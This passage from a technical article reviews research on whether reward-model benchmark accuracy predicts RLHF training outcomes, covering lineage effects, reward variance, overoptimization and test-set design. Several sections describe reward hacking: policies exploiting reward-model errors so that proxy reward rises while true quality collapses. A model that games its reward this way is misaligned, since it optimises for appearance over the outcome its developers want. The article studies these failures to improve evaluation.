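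Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams then trained them differently. A reward model built on Tulu shares the policy's later training, while one built on Llama Instruct doesn't. The drop persisted when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. A smaller drop appeared in the last two rows, where the reward model shares the policy's lineage but was trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs.

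Other benchmarks fail in the same way. The original RewardBench scores the reward models in the last five rows of the table higher than any in the first nine, yet all five produced worse policies than any of the nine. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest score would have done worse than one who picked at random from the table.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model itself, reusing its training data and settings but starting from a model in their own policy's lineage. This takes more compute than downloading a reward model, but far less than comparing candidates by training policies with them. In their work, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over the preference data took 64 GPU-hours, while a PPO run took 768.

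The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a general rule is limited. It comes from three mismatched reward models and one starting policy, and the experiments do not establish why lineage matters. Frick and colleagues' results don't fit the rule well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the smaller InternLM2 reward model, from an unrelated family, improved it far more than Skywork's Llama version did. However, they used DPO, so lineage may matter only for algorithms like PPO, in which the reward model scores new responses from the policy throughout training.

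### Tests in 2026

Other researchers have since tested RewardBench 2 with their own training runs, and the results are no better. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the researchers took 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four small language models. They trained with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and averaged three runs for every combination. ArmoRM served as the gold reward model. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4, even for versions of accuracy designed to predict training better, and in some settings it was negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 itself, used a different gold reward model, or had a GPT model judge the policies.

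*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives a sharper example, using two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The two models scored 87.9 and 88.5 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 on PPE's human-labelled pairs. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with each model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

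The two reward models differed in the reasons for their choices. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. The reward model whose policy collapsed made 36.7% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2 for reasons like this, compared with 20.1% for the other. A policy can learn to add bullet points much more easily than it can learn sympathy. Lai and colleagues report that a score that requires both the right choice and a sound reason predicts training results much better than accuracy does. However, they rely on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference reasons and to judge whether a reward model's reasons match them. The method also can't assess a reward model that outputs only a number.

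The length of training can also change which reward model looks better, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at 803 points on a gold rating, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge scored 542, so a single benchmark score could not have predicted both the peak and the final order.

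Some specialised benchmarks appear to predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced the CARE benchmark and tested it by training policies with 17 reward models. CARE scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

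*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge individual preferences. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to one user's question, but only the chosen answer meets that user's wishes. Human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but about 1.5 for meeting those wishes. No reward model exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Benchmark scores had a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised test sets. With best-of-16 sampling, the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both earlier sets.

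The improvement may not be real. Ma and colleagues used only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Using hundreds of pairs to measure each reward model's accuracy does not make up for having so few reward models, though they argue that it makes their rankings robust. They trained a very small policy, with 0.5 billion parameters. They also tested it on the benchmark's own questions and graded its answers against the same user wishes that define the benchmark's labels, which gives their benchmark an advantage over the other two.

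Many builders of new benchmarks still don't check them by training policies. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for instance, checks its ranking of reward models for legal questions with best-of-4 sampling. That is reasonable for developers who plan to use the reward model that way, but it is little evidence of how well the model would train a policy. Among the reward models in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 table, the best performer produced the worst PPO policy.

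## Why ranking accuracy does not determine the training result

A reward model's accuracy does not show which test items the model gets wrong, how far apart its scores are, or how it scores responses outside the test set. All of these affect what a policy learns.

### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

Suppose a reward model ranks the responses to a prompt correctly, except that it reverses the order of the better half. It then ranks an average response first and the best response near the middle. Two randomly drawn responses both come from the better half a quarter of the time, so the model's accuracy is 75%. A reward model that reverses the worse half instead is also 75% accurate.

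Best-of-19 sampling picks a response that is, on average, at the 95th percentile of the reward model's ranking. That response is also at the 95th percentile of true quality if the model has reversed the order of only the worse half of responses, but it is at the 55th percentile if the model has reversed only the better half. A random pick would average the 50th percentile.

The example is adapted from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the best possible policy under a KL penalty. That policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the highest-scoring responses dominate. According to the paper's calculations, a reward model that orders only the top 10% of responses correctly still gives a nearly optimal policy at moderate KL divergence. When the errors are at the top, the policy can look acceptable at first and then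 get much worse as the divergence grows.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicts results in practice. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the gain in gold score from optimizing against the tested model with the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model.

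The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. These figures are rough, since an appendix gives 0.48 for what appears to be the same PPO setup. The correlation also depends on how the reward models differ. In a best-of-N test, it was significantly lower among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes.

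Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's errors were pure noise:

$$r = r^* + z$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed. A policy that earns a higher $r$ has then gained partly in true reward and partly in noise. The researchers calculated accuracy from this model numerically, but a standard result for normal distributions gives a simple formula. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $r^*$, then:

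$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{real share of the gain} = \rho^2$$

When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, $\rho$ is about 0.71. Accuracy is then 75%, and a policy's true reward rises by half as much as its score.

| Variance of the noise, relative to the true reward | Accuracy | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 83% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
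| 3 | 67% | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | 10% |

If all errors were like this, developers would need to know only the accuracy, because each level of accuracy would correspond to one real share. The true reward would also never fall during optimization, but would rise more slowly than the score.

Real pairs of reward models departed from this curve. The gold score hardly fell, however hard the researchers optimized, when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. With a gold model trained on 15% flipped labels, the score fell noticeably for nearly all the tested models, even though accuracy was similar in some of these cases. Independent normal noise can't cause a fall, so some of the errors must have been concentrated among high-scoring responses.

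*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some reward errors are harmless or even useful. Training generally makes a response less likely if its score is below the policy's average, so how far below usually matters little. Underrating a mediocre response can help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The mediocre response started out more likely than the best one, so a policy trained on the true reward first settled on it and stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, an error that lowers ranking accuracy, the policy moved straight to the best one.

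### Accuracy ignores the size of score gaps

A reward model that scores two responses 0.9 and 0.1 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. But algorithms such as PPO adjust a response's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the narrower gap gives the policy a much weaker signal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to write:

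$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

In this formula, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled from the policy and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly the same score to all of another's.

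Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on how long the policy must train before its average reward rises by a given amount. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. It is proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. If the two responses in the example are equally likely, the variance is 0.16 for the reward model with the wide gap and 0.0001 for the one with the narrow gap, which makes the minimum time about 12 times longer for the second model.

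Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This has been proved for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. In the proof, the inaccurate model puts nearly every pair of responses in the wrong order but gives one good response a far higher score than the rest, so the policy quickly learns to produce it.

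Multiplying all the scores by a constant increases their variance, but it also amplifies the noise that comes from training the policy on a limited sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results, and the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of text from other models. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

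| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% of prompts using the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| *True reward itself* | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

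The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate, but the policy improved significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's.

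These correlations come from six reward models, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Ranking the five ordinary reward models by variance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so only the sixth model, which the researchers built for this purpose, distinguishes the two explanations. The experiment confirms that very low variance can slow training, but it doesn't establish how often variance explains the differences between reward models that developers use.

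The correlations also describe only early training. Over a longer run, the true reward levels off sooner with a learned reward model and may fall because of reward hacking. More accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence. Variance therefore seems to affect mainly how fast the policy improves, while accuracy seems to affect mainly how far it can improve before the reward model's errors stop further gains.

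In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned also rose the most during training, but the true reward didn't rise to match. High variance doesn't help if the reward model favors the wrong outputs. The best reward model's dependence on the policy could also help explain the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

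Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. The DPO pairs in Frick and colleagues' experiment also depended only on each reward model's ranking of the responses, which may be why accuracy was the best predictor in PPE.

### Training moves the policy to new responses

A test set stays fixed while the policy changes. As training continues, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those it learned from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this problem as extrapolation.

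Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees low regret, meaning that little true reward is lost. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen even when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

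For example, suppose the initial policy produces a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above everything else. The other responses have similar scores, in the correct order. The reward model then ranks about 99.98% of random pairs of the policy's responses correctly, and a test set of a few thousand pairs might not contain the bad response.

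The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the bad response by about $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 485 million, so the policy gives the bad response almost every time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148, and the bad response appears about 1.5% of the time. A strong penalty limits the error, but it also stops the policy from learning good responses that are equally rare at the start.

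A worst-case theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors on sufficiently unlikely responses barely affect training. The two results are compatible because the second covers only responses below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Errors on rare responses are therefore mainly a danger under long or aggressive optimization.

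In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy's gold rating peaked and then collapsed. During the collapse, its rating from the reward model used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The reward model didn't change, so its accuracy on any fixed test set stayed the same while the gold rating fell. The paper doesn't identify why the two ratings diverged.

### Whether to test on the policy's own responses

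The evidence is mixed on whether testing a reward model on on-policy responses makes its accuracy a better predictor of the result of optimization. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four language models, including the one they later optimized. For best-of-N, accuracy on that model's own responses was the worst predictor of the four, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original RewardBench responses. For PPO, it was the best of the four, with a correlation of 0.65. The RewardBench responses reached 0.61, and the difference is within the noise.

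Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. Of their five ordinary reward models, the one trained entirely on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models like this one trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The difference probably comes from how the two teams built their reward models. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in one shared dataset, so none of their reward models had a particular advantage on responses from one source. Razin and colleagues deliberately varied the source. Public reward models also learn from different sources, so a developer choosing among them has more reason to worry about the mismatch than Wen and colleagues' result suggests.

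*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports reward models that improved on validation data without improving results on downstream tasks. These reward models were trained on responses from a model weaker or stronger than the policy, and the validation data came from the same source as the training responses.

Testing on the policy's own responses is therefore a sensible but incomplete check. Both teams sampled responses from the policy before training, so the samples may not include the responses that a heavily optimized policy will write.

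### Designing better test sets

Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more responses per prompt. With five responses instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best of the other ranking measures they tried reached 0.69. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers held the number of comparisons constant, the extra responses brought no significant advantage for PPO.

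*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not count a wrong ordering as a mistake if every rejected response still has a score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) first measured how badly each reward model performs as optimization increases, then looked for test sets that could predict this measurement with little compute. They worked mainly with mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct.

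Their measure, the degree of overoptimization $\gamma$, compares two best-of-N curves. One curve, $f$, gives the true reward when the true reward itself is used to choose the response. The other, $g$, gives the true reward when the reward model is used. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ as the end of the measured range:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

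A $\gamma$ of 0 means that choosing with the reward model works as well as choosing with the true reward, and a value near 1 means that the reward model brings almost no improvement. The name is slightly misleading, because a reward model that brings no improvement gets a $\gamma$ of 1 even if the true reward never falls. For one policy, the 14 reward models ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so a substitute that needs fewer would be useful.

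Kim and colleagues compared 16 test set designs. The table gives the squared correlation ($r^2$) between reward models' scores on some of these designs and the models' $\gamma$ for that policy.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | What counts as success | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.18 |
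| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from Qwen1.5-7B | Correct one scores higher | 0.68 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from random models | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.41 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.89 |
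| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 0.94 |

The design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, shown in the first row, predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (short pieces of text) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Kim and colleagues therefore advise making the correct and wrong responses as similar as possible except in correctness. They also recommend several comparisons per problem, with responses from many different models. The sixth row shows that rewriting one answer in several styles is a poor substitute.

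The same approach was also tried on code and safety, using best-of-16 sampling and nine reward models. On code, the design predicted results better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety, it had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, but $r^2$ was not significant.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test set to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. One design had an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO results. Scoring a reward model on whether every correct response beats every wrong one predicted $\gamma$ better than scoring it on the share of correctly ordered pairs, but predicted PPO results less well. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and suggest using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, not as the goal of its design.

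The evidence for that reversal is weak. It comes from only nine or ten PPO policies per starting model. For one starting model, their scores on 500 problems ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The warning is still reasonable, because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N sampling and so does not reflect the score gaps that affect PPO.
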